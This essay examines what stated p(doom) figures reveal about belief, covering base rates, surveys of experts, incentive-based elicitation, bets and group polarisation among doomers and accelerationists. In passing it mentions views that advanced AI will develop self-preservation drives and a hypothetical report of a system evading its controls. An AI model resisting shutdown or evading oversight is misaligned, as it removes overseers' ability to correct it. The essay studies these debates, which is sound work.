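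Isaac King accuses accelerationists in general of "motivated innumeracy". He says they dismiss p(doom) as a made-up number, and often end up rejecting probability theory altogether when somebody explains it to them. According to King, 60% of them ignore the explanation. The other 40%, he says, accept only probabilities based on past frequencies, but find a suitable frequency for any event they already have a feeling about and reject all others as too speculative.

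King's 60% and 40% seem to be a joke, and he apparently didn't count anybody to get them. When a reader objected that an article he had linked proved nothing about accelerationists, he replied that it wasn't meant to, and that the denials he had in mind were mostly on Twitter. His charge does describe part of Verdon's interview quite well. Verdon has historical cases for tyranny but none for a future in which humans merge with AI, yet he was willing to call that future the most likely one. Still, the argument that p(doom) has no base rate deserves an answer, even if the person making it has a bad motive.

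A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Insurers can price car policies because millions of people have already driven and had accidents. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. To estimate the chance of an event that has not yet happened, an old rule from Laplace adds 2 to the number of trials so far and divides 1 by the result. If each century is a trial, the rule gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction per century. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests roughly 0.01%. But every other human species has died out, some not long after ours arrived, and Sutton himself wondered aloud whether we might be like the Neanderthals.

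These are base rates, and they support different estimates. None of the 3,000 centuries contained a machine cleverer than people, so people disagree about whether they are relevant. We also couldn't have observed our own extinction, because we wouldn't be here. Past frequencies can't settle the question, but some estimates are still more reasonable than others. Nobody had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11, and the astronauts still had good reason to care whether their chance of dying was 1% or 50%.

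Some effective altruists have made a better version of the argument themselves. Forecasts lose accuracy quickly as the period gets longer, and experts tend to overestimate the dangers in their own field, so we should treat anyone's p(doom) as a very rough figure. In the discussion of King's post, a critic said that such guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Applied to the odds, that error turns an estimate of 10% into a range from about 1% to 53%, which is narrower than the 0% to 100% the critic claimed. The range includes the figures of Ord, Bengio and Christiano, so their disagreement might be mostly noise, but it excludes those of LeCun and Yudkowsky.

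We could test King's charge by asking accelerationists how likely they think welcome events are that, like extinction, have no base rate, such as AI doubling human life expectancy by 2100. If they gave confident numbers for those but refused for extinction, their objection to guessing would be selective. We should ask doomers the same questions, since they might be just as selective in the other direction. Anyone who refuses to answer all of the questions is being consistent.

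### Refusals that aren't about probability

Some people refuse to give a number because they distrust whoever raised the subject. In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself with *Dear AI Companies*, which asked the companies to stop what he calls "doom trolling". As an analogy, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, they must stop immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, explaining what a product does and saying they don't intend to end the world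 with it.

By September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a similar question had reached the general public, and Axios asked why we are racing towards something its own builders believe could destroy us. But Newport's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a company thinks the danger is real, expects its rivals to carry on regardless, and believes it can make the outcome safer by staying in the race. Newport gives a version of this argument to Ford, where it sounds ridiculous because Ford could repair its trucks. The argument might be just as self-serving when an AI company makes it, but Newport would need to show that.

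A reader of Newport's post cited the fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and carried on. Another replied that those companies hid the danger, while the AI companies advertise it, presumably to attract investment. Either way, a company can believe that its product is dangerous and keep selling it, though Newport thinks this would be too monstrous for the belief to be sincere.

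Newport gives no probability in the post. As a computer scientist, he assures readers that companies can build useful products on today's AI without moving towards existential harm. Plenty of doomers would agree, since they fear more powerful systems than today's. Andreessen made a similar accusation in 2023. According to Fudzilla, he said that big technology companies promoted doomsday views because they stood to make money from them. Newport wants to spare the public anxiety, and Andreessen invests in AI. Neither accusation applies to people who warn of doom without selling AI, such as Hinton and Yudkowsky.

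People inside the field also decline to give a number, or give one so vague that it is nearly a refusal. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is in the encyclopedia table at 10–90%. The odds at the top of that range are 81 times the odds at the bottom. His answer is almost useless as a forecast, but it shows that he takes the danger seriously and distrusts anyone who is sure about it. Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, is listed at 0–10%, which is just as vague but suggests he is much calmer. If Mann meant the 0 literally, he would have a problem with Bayes' rule too, but he probably just meant "low".

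King also refuses, avoiding the term p(doom) entirely. He recommends specifying the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary phrases such as "It's risky" with everybody else. To get people used to numbers, he would start with harmless ones, like "60% I'll go to the party tonight". His post was advice to people trying to reduce the risk from AI, so anyone who took his refusal as a sign of skepticism would be wrong.

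## How much does a stated number still tell us about belief?

People who call p(doom) a badge often complain that they learn little about anyone's beliefs from it. That could be true even if nobody cared about belonging to a camp, because people who state a p(doom) are often answering different questions. We should work out how much of the confusion comes from definitions before we blame loyalty.

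### One column, several questions

In the autumn of 2026, editors of the encyclopedia table added three people whose figures are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" is the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, gives 50%, but only if somebody builds superintelligence. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives 5–50%. His range depends on what counts as doom, and he includes "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role.

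Irving and Hubinger could agree about everything, even though Irving's number in the table is about five times Hubinger's. Consider a hypothetical researcher, Nora, who sees a 25% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years and a 70% chance that somebody builds it this century. If it is built, she sees a 40% chance that it kills everyone and a 10% chance that it leaves survivors permanently powerless. She also sees a 5% chance that nobody builds it but AI helps cause some other permanent catastrophe this century, such as a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers.

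| What Nora takes the question to be | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone within ten years? (Hubinger) | 10%, if extinction follows soon after superintelligence |
| Will AI kill everyone this century? | 28% |
| Will AI play a part in any kind of doom this century? (close to Aaronson's broadest sense) | 40% |
| If somebody builds superintelligence, will it end in doom? (Irving) | 50% |

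Nora could truthfully post any of these figures. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) say in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the term typically means human extinction within the 21st century, which would make her answer 28%. They write p(doom|TAI) for the chance of extinction given transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. This notation would remove one ambiguity, but hardly anybody uses it in casual conversation.

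A LessWrong contributor has met people who think AI might well kill 99.999% of us but would keep a few thousand alive for science, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about zero. Others give a low number because they assume that governments and companies will slow down as superintelligence gets closer. Anyone who hears "2%" from someone in the second group may think she opposes a slowdown, when her optimism depends on one.

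Geoffrey Hinton's two figures, over 50% on his own reading of the evidence and 10–20% once he allows for other people's opinions, can both be sincere, but they suit different purposes. Suppose Carl privately thinks 10% and says so. Dora privately thinks 50%, but after hearing Carl she reports 30%, the average of their views. A journalist who averages the two reported figures gets 20%, although the average of the private ones is 30%. Carl's opinion gets three-quarters of the weight because Dora had already included it in her figure. A journalist pooling many people's judgements should therefore ask what each would have said before hearing the others, while someone who wants to know how Hinton would bet should use the 10–20% figure.

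A number that has moved towards other people's is not necessarily an identity signal. Hinton's lower figure, for example, moved away from the doomers' end of the range and towards the profession as a whole.

A speaker's estimate can also change a great deal while his camp stays the same. In December 2023, Dan Hendrycks put his P(doom) at more than 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, which is about a sixteenfold increase in the odds. A listener who used his number only to identify his side would have learned nothing from the increase.

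### Do the numbers follow from reasons?

If someone's p(doom) reflects a belief, it should fit with their other views on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the AI safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that he also took part in. Despite the title, he reports no p(doom) figures from respondents. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, read a short article, and rated the statements again.

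The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always turn them off, a view Field calls seeing AI as a controllable tool. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

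These clusters are what we would expect if a p(doom) summarised a whole view of AI, since one of a person's answers is a good guide to the others. But we would also expect them if people adopted their group's opinions as a set. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether the opinions or the group membership came first.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, and those who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were somewhat more worried. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for Yudkowsky's point that most goals give a planner reason to seek power. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The correlation between familiarity with the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was bigger for "scalable oversight", the problem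 of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. Terms like "instrumental convergence" come from the safety movement, so knowing them could mark group membership much as using "p(doom)" does. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, at most ten people, but if they were both fluent in the jargon and very worried, they could account for much of such a weak correlation.

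Reading an article didn't clearly change respondents' minds. Field randomly assigned them one of three pieces about the dangers of advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. He sees this as a sign of settled worldviews and suspects that some respondents may have been defensive. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per article, and a few minutes' reading shouldn't change an expert's mind much.

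A single number can leave out a lot, as one pair of answers shows. While 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are consistent, since someone who hears 50% all the time, believes the risk is 3%, and thinks a 3% risk is terrible would agree with both statements.

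*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the arguments people give, using transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently listed each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third merged the lists. The models also sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values.

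The researchers found 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and judged that 82% of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. They then looked for the root disagreements in those pairs, meaning the ones that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
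|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what will follow from it. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at less than 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.999999%, both treat extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when there may be no second chance. A person could answer these questions by thinking about AI, but nobody could work out from the two numbers that these were the points in dispute.

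This is the best evidence so far that there are reasons behind the positions, but it doesn't show that the reasons came first. Someone defending their camp's number out of loyalty would also talk about causes and forecasts, because that is how people argue about the future. The researchers say they studied the reasoning people express, which may not be what led them to their opinions. In 76% of cases, the models had to fill in at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the summaries are accurate but doesn't show that the speakers were sincere.

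Someone could extend the study to test crowding out directly, since many of these guests have stated a p(doom) somewhere. One group of readers would see a guest's arguments, with the name, number and camp removed, and guess the number. A second group would guess from the camp alone. If the first group guessed better, and could tell a 20% doomer from an 80% doomer, the numbers would reflect the guests' reasons as well as their camps. If both groups did equally well, the arguments would have added no information beyond the camp.

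### One bit

Liron Shapira accepts much of the case against p(doom). In reply to a LessWrong essay by someone who hates the term, he wrote that if nearly everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether the best answer was 30% or 70% would be a waste of a debate. But many of his guests are far outside that range. He thinks a guest's answer may give him only "about 1 bit of useful information", but he considers that bit important because he learns from it where to begin.

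A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If two-thirds of guests give a number in the 10–90% range, learning whether a guest's number falls in that range gives us 0.92 bits, so Shapira's estimate is about right. A number in whole percentages could in theory carry nearly seven bits, so he is conceding that most of the apparent detail is useless.

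Shapira's example is a debate between Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the technology policy analyst Dean Ball. He found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, and he thinks these numbers largely explain their different policies. Both numbers are outside the range, so they give the same answer to Shapira's yes-or-no question. To tell them apart, we also need to know which side of the range each is on. If the guests outside the range were evenly split between high and low, knowing the side would raise the total to about 1.25 bits.

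Shapira's defence may support the critics more than he intends. The part of the answer he finds useful is whether someone is very confident of doom, very confident against it, or somewhere in between, and sorting people this way comes close to sorting them into camps. It also doesn't show whether Ball opposes strict rules because he thinks the risk is tiny, or thinks the risk is tiny partly because he dislikes strict rules. We could find out by asking each man what he would support if he accepted the other's number. If Ball said he would favour a ban at 90%, his policy would depend on his forecast. If he said he would still oppose a ban, the number would explain much less than Shapira thinks.

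The essay objects mainly to false precision. People realise that "I'm worried about AI" is vague and ask what the speaker means, but "p(doom) = 40%" sounds definite, so two people can disagree completely without noticing. The essay recommends asking what has changed a person's mind instead, and there is a good argument for this. Suppose a pessimist lowers their estimate from 99% to 90% after reading about a promising safety technique, and an optimist raises theirs from 1% to 10% after seeing a disturbing experiment. Both have changed their odds by a factor of 11. Judging by their current numbers, the pessimist seems to bring bad news and the optimist good news, even though the pessimist has learned something reassuring and the optimist something disturbing.

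On the other hand, people asked for a number sometimes reveal beliefs they wouldn't otherwise share. Another person in the discussion described safety researchers who are cheerful enough to pass for optimists, although some of them think we will probably all die. If you ask how high the risk is, they say "high", which a climate scientist might also say about climate change. They give a straight answer only when someone asks for their p(doom), and some complain about the term first. Because these researchers had been keeping quiet about their numbers, they are unlikely to have been using them as identity signals.

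Defining the question helps too. One participant in a forecasting tournament on extinction risks found it frustrating to argue over a carefully defined p(doom), but he learned that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century at all. This suggests a way to tell vagueness from loyalty. Agreeing on a definition should bring the camps' numbers closer together if they differ only because people mean different things, but not if people state them out of loyalty.

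### What happens when honesty pays

Americans who support the president's party tend to say the economy is doing better than the party's opponents say it is, even when the question has a factual answer. The two groups might really believe different things, or they might be answering to support their side, which researchers call expressive responding. Political scientists test this more directly by paying some people for correct answers. If payment brings the two groups' answers closer together, some of the original gap was expressive.

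In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) paid some respondents for correct answers in two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency. They offered $1 per correct answer in the 2004 survey of 618 people and $2 in the 2008 survey of 1,511, while the other respondents got nothing extra. The questions covered matters such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. The researchers counted errors that flattered the respondent's own party and subtracted those that flattered the other side.

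Without payment, 39.6% of answers were flattering errors and 28.1% were unflattering ones, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the figures were 34.8% and 28.7%, a bias of 6.1 points. Payment removed almost half of the bias, though the margin of error is wide, and the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The remaining bias might have been sincere, or a dollar or two might have been too little to stop people from giving flattering answers they didn't believe.

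In the 2008 survey, a message saying that it was really important to answer as accurately as possible reduced bias about as much as paying people did. The bias was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message.

In the study by Prior and colleagues, politically knowledgeable people were the most biased without incentives to be accurate. Incentives affected them most, and removed the link between knowledge and bias. If people who argue about AI are similar, we should expect those who know the subject best to shade their answers most toward their side, but also to be capable of more accurate ones. Incentives seemed to have only about half as much effect when the questions mentioned Bush, though this difference could be chance. "P(doom)" may remind people of their side much as the president's name does, so a researcher would do better to ask about "the probability that AI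 causes human extinction by 2100".

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two similar experiments and also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The economist Bryan Caplan had long argued that people indulge in irrational politics because it does them so little harm. He wrote in the blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that the effects were large enough to surprise even him.

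Paying for "don't know" matters because not everyone who gives a partisan answer knows a better one. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), one of whom co-wrote the earlier study by Prior, found that the gap between the parties is about 40% smaller when a survey drops features that encourage guessing. They dispute the idea that partisans knowingly give wrong answers, and argue that people who don't know the answer make a guess that suits their side.

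Levin doesn't seem to have had a real p(doom) to conceal when she said "maybe twenty" at the party, though her answer would be easy to mistake for pretence. The invented example of two camps left out people like her, who may have no settled belief until somebody asks.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Experimenters can't get honest p(doom) estimates simply by paying for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of a manager who wants to know the chance that his firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If he promises to pay an employee for accuracy at the end of the quarter, she should report zero, whatever she thinks, because she will get paid only if the firm survives.

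The same thing happens with extinction. Suppose a researcher promises to pay 1 − r² dollars if humanity survives the century and 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if it doesn't, where r is the probability of extinction that you report. This is a standard rule for rewarding honest forecasts. If a dollar were worth the same to you in both cases and you believed the risk was q, your expected payment would be

(1 − q)(1 − r²) + q(1 − (1 − r)²),

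which is largest when r = q, so you should tell the truth. But if everyone is dead, the second payment is worth nothing, and you are left with (1 − q)(1 − r²). That is largest when r = 0, whatever q is. Someone who believes the risk is 50% would expect 37.5 cents for saying so and 50 cents for saying zero.

A prediction market on extinction would also be a poor measure of belief. Nobody who bets on extinction could enjoy the winnings, so the price would stay near zero even if every trader thought extinction was likely. The low price would show only that traders know this, though skeptics could cite it as proof that nobody puts money on doom.

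Some schemes pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, without waiting to see what happens. These could be used for p(doom), but they are risky in a group that uses the number to signal membership. If everyone expects the others to say 90%, a scheme that rewards agreement could pay them all to say 90%, whatever they believe.

### Bets and other substitutes

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Caplan found a partial solution to the problem of betting on the end of the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky could benefit from the bet even if the world ended.

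Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan doesn't show whether he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was 30% or 99%. He received $100 in 2017 and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. If he could do no better than keep the $100 level with inflation, the bet made sense only if he put the chance of doom above 50%. If he could earn 3% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $147 in 13 years, and the bet made sense at anything above 27%. If he would otherwise have had to borrow at 5.5% above inflation, the bet was an ordinary loan, which he could accept without expecting doom at all.

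Ignoring interest, somebody who was 95% sure of doom by 2030 could promise up to $2,000 in return for Caplan's $100 without expecting to lose money. Yudkowsky had no reason to offer that much if Caplan would settle for $200, and Caplan might have doubted that he would ever see $2,000. To measure belief properly, someone would need to offer each person many such bets at different prices, with a deposit to guarantee payment, and see where they stopped accepting. The sums would have to be large enough to matter. A $100 bet between two well-known writers is partly a public display, so it is a bit like an identity signal too.

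Such bets also work badly for people who expect doom to be far off. Someone who puts extinction this century at 40%, with nearly all of that probability after 2050, would need a contract lasting decades, and most bettors would die before it ended even without an AI catastrophe.

Short-term forecasts avoid this problem because the forecasters will still be alive to be paid. Worried and skeptical people could forecast whether an AI system will be able to do a certain kind of work by the end of next year, or whether a developer will report that a system evaded its controls. A randomly chosen half would be paid for accuracy. If doomers and accelerationists gave very different unpaid forecasts but similar paid ones, we would know that they exaggerate about AI when no money is at stake, and we would have more reason to suspect their p(doom)s. This evidence would be indirect, because nobody will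 ever check a forecast of extinction, and a person could be honest about next year's models and still show off about extinction.

Choices about money and careers can show that someone takes the danger seriously, but it is hard to infer a probability from them. Growiec and Prettner modeled a planner acting for humanity and found that even a low chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal on safety. If so, someone who believes the risk is 5% and someone who believes it is 50% might both work on AI safety and give away much of their income, and we couldn't tell them apart from those choices.

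People who are equally worried may also make opposite choices. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the danger, while Hubinger, who publicly supported him, still leads alignment research there. Staying is consistent with Hubinger's number if he thinks that research lowers the risk. We would learn more from a choice that only makes sense at certain probabilities. For example, a worker could choose between an ordinary pension and one that pays much more in total but only after 2045. Someone who thinks we will probably all be dead by then should take the ordinary one, but so should anyone who is in poor health or wants to retire early.

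### An experiment on p(doom)

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses payments, bets or appeals for accuracy to test whether people's stated p(doom)s match their beliefs, though a small or unpublished one would be easy to miss. The closest evidence is a large anonymous survey of AI researchers from 2023, in which, by Field's account, roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. They had no audience to impress, so many people evidently hold fairly high numbers in private. But most of them don't state a number in public, so we can't compare their private and public answers.

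The message in red type suggests an easy way to do better, because it can be used even when nobody knows the right answer. A researcher could recruit doomers and accelerationists, define extinction and the period exactly, and ask for a probability anonymously, with "don't know" as an option. Half of each camp, chosen at random, would first read a request to set aside what their side thinks and answer as accurately as they can. If the request brought the camps closer together, at least some of the usual gap would be cheering for their side or motivated guessing. If it didn't, people might be sincere, or they might have biased their own beliefs so thoroughly that the request makes no difference.

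The study would need more people than Field's. Suppose the typical doomer says 20% and the typical accelerationist 0.8%, so their odds differ by a factor of about 30, and that people's odds typically differ from their camp's average by a factor of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a message that halved the gap between camps on the log-odds scale, the researcher would need about 220 people who gave a number. If the message removed only a quarter of the gap, she would need about 900. An answer of exactly zero can't be placed on that scale, but offering "less than one in a million" as the lowest answer would solve the problem.

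## Does displaying the numbers harden the camps?

Critics of p(doom) suspect that displaying numbers helps make members of each camp more certain of catastrophe or of safety. They also suspect that it encourages members to stop listening to outsiders and to make it unpleasant to leave. Their case rests mostly on analogies with religion, politics and internet forums. Reporters have documented plenty of hostility between the camps, and two forecasting studies found that worried and skeptical people seldom persuaded each other, but neither the reporters nor the researchers set out to measure the effect of displaying a number.

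### From a view to a label

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had assumed that a "doomer" was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but a few people the contributor polled at a party defined the word differently. The contributor mainly objected to having such a word at all. Someone who says "given the evidence I have, I think catastrophe is likely" can change her mind when the evidence changes, but calling her a doomer turns her view into a fact about what sort of person she is. The label also creates a second group, the non-doomers. Since people's beliefs tend to resemble their friends', both groups are easy to single out and insult.

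The contributor suggested longer phrases, such as "people who assign 80+% to doom", partly because they are awkward to say, which might lead speakers to discuss the arguments instead of the people. The contributor admitted that a group can adopt an insult until it no longer offends, as the rationalists seem to have done with "rats", but thought that even a harmless label would turn a forecast into an identity.

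This argument borrows from the essayist Paul Graham. *Keep Your Identity Small* (Graham, 2009) claims that people can never argue fruitfully about something that has become part of their identity. Graham's main examples are religion and politics, but he says programmers fight over programming languages in the same way. Whether a topic causes such fights depends on who is arguing. A discussion of a battle is likely to go badly if it includes citizens of the countries that fought it, but not if the battle took place in the Bronze Age, because nobody would know which side to be on. Graham advises people to let as few things into their identity as possible. He thinks it is better not to identify with a group at all than to identify with one and tolerate the others.

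Graham gives no data, and his "never" is too strong, since people do sometimes argue each other out of a religion or a party. His advice clearly applies to labels like "doomer" and "e/acc", but less clearly to numbers. Someone who says "I'm at 30%" can move to 25% next month more easily than someone who says "I'm a doomer" can drop the label, so a person could give a number specifically to avoid the label. The number becomes a label only when listeners decide that everyone in a certain range is the same kind of person. Business Insider did that when it told readers that a high p(doom) makes you a doomer, and so did Levin when she described how people with high numbers spend their money.

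### Ignoring people whose numbers are too far away

In August 2025, a commenter in the discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* complained that people with a high number often say it is correct to ignore people with a low one, and vice versa. He called this "explicitly endorsed evaporative cooling".

He gave no examples. Shapira, the best-known person who sorts people by their numbers, calls a figure like 0.1% crazy, but he still invites the people who hold it onto his show and argues with them for an hour. If others do ignore distant numbers, they probably hear mainly from people who already agree with them. Psychologists have found that discussion often leaves a like-minded group more confident and more extreme, even when its members have exchanged little information. Some of that shift can be reasonable, because other sensible people's agreement is evidence, but people tend to forget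 that their friends may have got their opinions from the same place.

Strictly, evaporative cooling refers to the effect of members leaving a group. Yudkowsky proposed the idea in his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier that only the fastest atoms can cross. Each escaping atom carries away more than the average energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar happens to a group after a failed prophecy or a scandal, when the most skeptical members leave and no longer restrain the others.

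To see how this could work with p(doom), suppose a group has five members with estimates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and that anyone 30 or more percentage points below the group's mean feels out of place and leaves.

| Members' numbers | Mean | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | 50% | The member at 10% |
| 30, 50, 70, 90% | 60% | The member at 30% |
| 50, 70, 90% | 70% | Nobody |

The mean has risen from 50% to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. The member at 30% was only 20 points below the mean at the start and would have stayed if the member at 10% had not left. Yudkowsky warns that when a group gets rid of its oddballs, somebody who used to be ordinary becomes the new oddball. He advises waiting until well after an expulsion seems justified before carrying it out.

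The outcome depends heavily on the rule for when members leave. If members tolerate a gap of 40 points from the mean, nobody leaves. If they leave when they are 30 or more points above or below the mean, the members at 10% and 90% both go, the mean stays at 50%, and the group ends up more moderate than it began. So a group grows more extreme only if it tolerates moderates less than extremists. Nobody knows whether that is true of people worried about AI.

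Evaporative cooling also has a large effect only if many members leave. The rise in the mean equals the number of leavers divided by the number of stayers, times the gap between the original mean and the leavers' mean. In the example that is 2/3 × 30, or 20 points. In 2011 LessWrong users discussed whether evaporative cooling explained the strict new rules of a polygamous Mormon sect, and one of them noted that only about 1% of the members had left. If 1% of a group left, its mean p(doom) could rise by about one point at most.

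Cooling can raise the average in both camps without changing the spread of opinion in the debate as a whole. Suppose the member at 10% joins a camp of five people who all say 1%. That camp's mean rises to 2.5%, and the mean of the camp the member left rises too, but the ten people's numbers are the same as before. Detecting cooling would therefore require following the people who left.

Displaying numbers might make the camps harden faster, since a member can tell that she is 40 points below the mean only if the others share their numbers. But it might also slow the hardening. Someone at 10% who hears only alarmed talk may assume that everyone around her is at 90%, and be relieved to learn that Toby Ord is at 10% too.

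Yudkowsky's evidence consists of anecdotes, none of which involves AI. On a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings with technology, a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians quit, and the list's politics shifted to the left. Followers of the novelist Ayn Rand reportedly became more fanatical after a scandal split them. He also cites the flying saucer cult described in the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, which one member left as soon as the saucer failed to land. That case is now disputed, and LessWrong users discussed it in November 2025 under the heading "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'".

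People can also sort themselves into camps without identity signals or hostility. Suppose the case for doom has five steps, and 80% of thoughtful readers accept each one. About a third accept all five and join the worried camp. The rest drop out at different steps, each for a reason that 80% of the readers who reached that step rejected. A member of the camp would then find that almost everyone she knows who has studied the argument believes it, and that almost none of them is impressed by any particular skeptic's objection. This could make her very confident.

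### The quarrels of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025, and members of the Trump administration treated this as a defeat for the doomers. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter introduction to an MIT Technology Review feature, quotes David Sacks, the venture capitalist then in charge of the administration's AI policy, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser from the technology industry, said the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who puts p(doom) at 70–80%, called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

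The journalist interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety or governance. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but they were as committed to the cause as ever. They had responded to the evidence, though an accelerationist might take their commitment as proof that no evidence can move them. GPT-5 was a reason to expect AGI later, but only a weak reason to think that AGI would be safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for worry was never about AGI being imminent, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the problem would be urgent even if AGI were 30 years away. The journalist had also chosen some of the movement's biggest names, who are the least likely to announce that they have lost interest.

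The angriest exchange of 2026 began that spring, when Aella, a writer popular with the rationalists, advertised Plz Don't Kill Us, a free month's stay in Berkeley for people willing to make short videos. Clarke reports that Marc Andreessen called the movement's leaders a grift and described its followers as young people who "believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". He also reports that Guillaume Verdon wrote of "psyop factories", called the project evil, and predicted mass anxiety that would be more dangerous than AI products. Clarke says he would side with the accelerationists if he had to choose, but he finds their indifference to harm "a little psychopathic".

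Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a report by a journalist who visited twice, gives a fuller picture, though Transformer's publisher also funds AI journalism and has ties to the people in the report. Nearly 60 people moved into Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre, for July. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject, or leave. Yudkowsky's institute paid part of the cost. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had finished its own eight-week course for content creators a couple of weeks before he attacked the Lighthaven programme.

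The organisers said they had tried hard not to run an "indoctrination camp". They told participants that they didn't have to mention AI, and one organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make a video against taking extinction seriously. But he admitted that people always have some incentive to agree with whoever is running things. The journalist watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that argued the other side.

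This describes well how a group can lean one way without anyone giving orders, but it is poor evidence that the participants' opinions changed. The application form asked for each person's take on AI, but the journalist reports no comparison between those answers and their later views. The organisers had also picked the participants, and nearly everyone the journalist spoke to had applied because of Aella. P(doom) also seems to have played little part. The journalist describes crude icebreakers, a party at which guests volunteered for unpleasant experiences, and a protest march, but doesn't describe anyone trading numbers.

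Andreessen and Verdon didn't mention anyone's probability either. They attacked a label, the money behind it and the motives of the people who adopt it. Andreessen had been doing so for years. Fortune reported in June 2023 that he accused the "thought police" of holding AI back and set out to refute a list of "doomer" myths. That was six months before the New York Times and Business Insider explained p(doom) to their readers, so the number can't have started his quarrel, although it may since have given both sides something to use against each other.

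### People who change their numbers

Displaying a number doesn't seem to stop people from changing it, since several public figures have changed theirs. Dan Hendrycks's number roughly quadrupled in two years, Zvi Mowshowitz's rose to 70% by September 2025, and the streamer Destiny raised his during his conversation with Shapira in February 2026.

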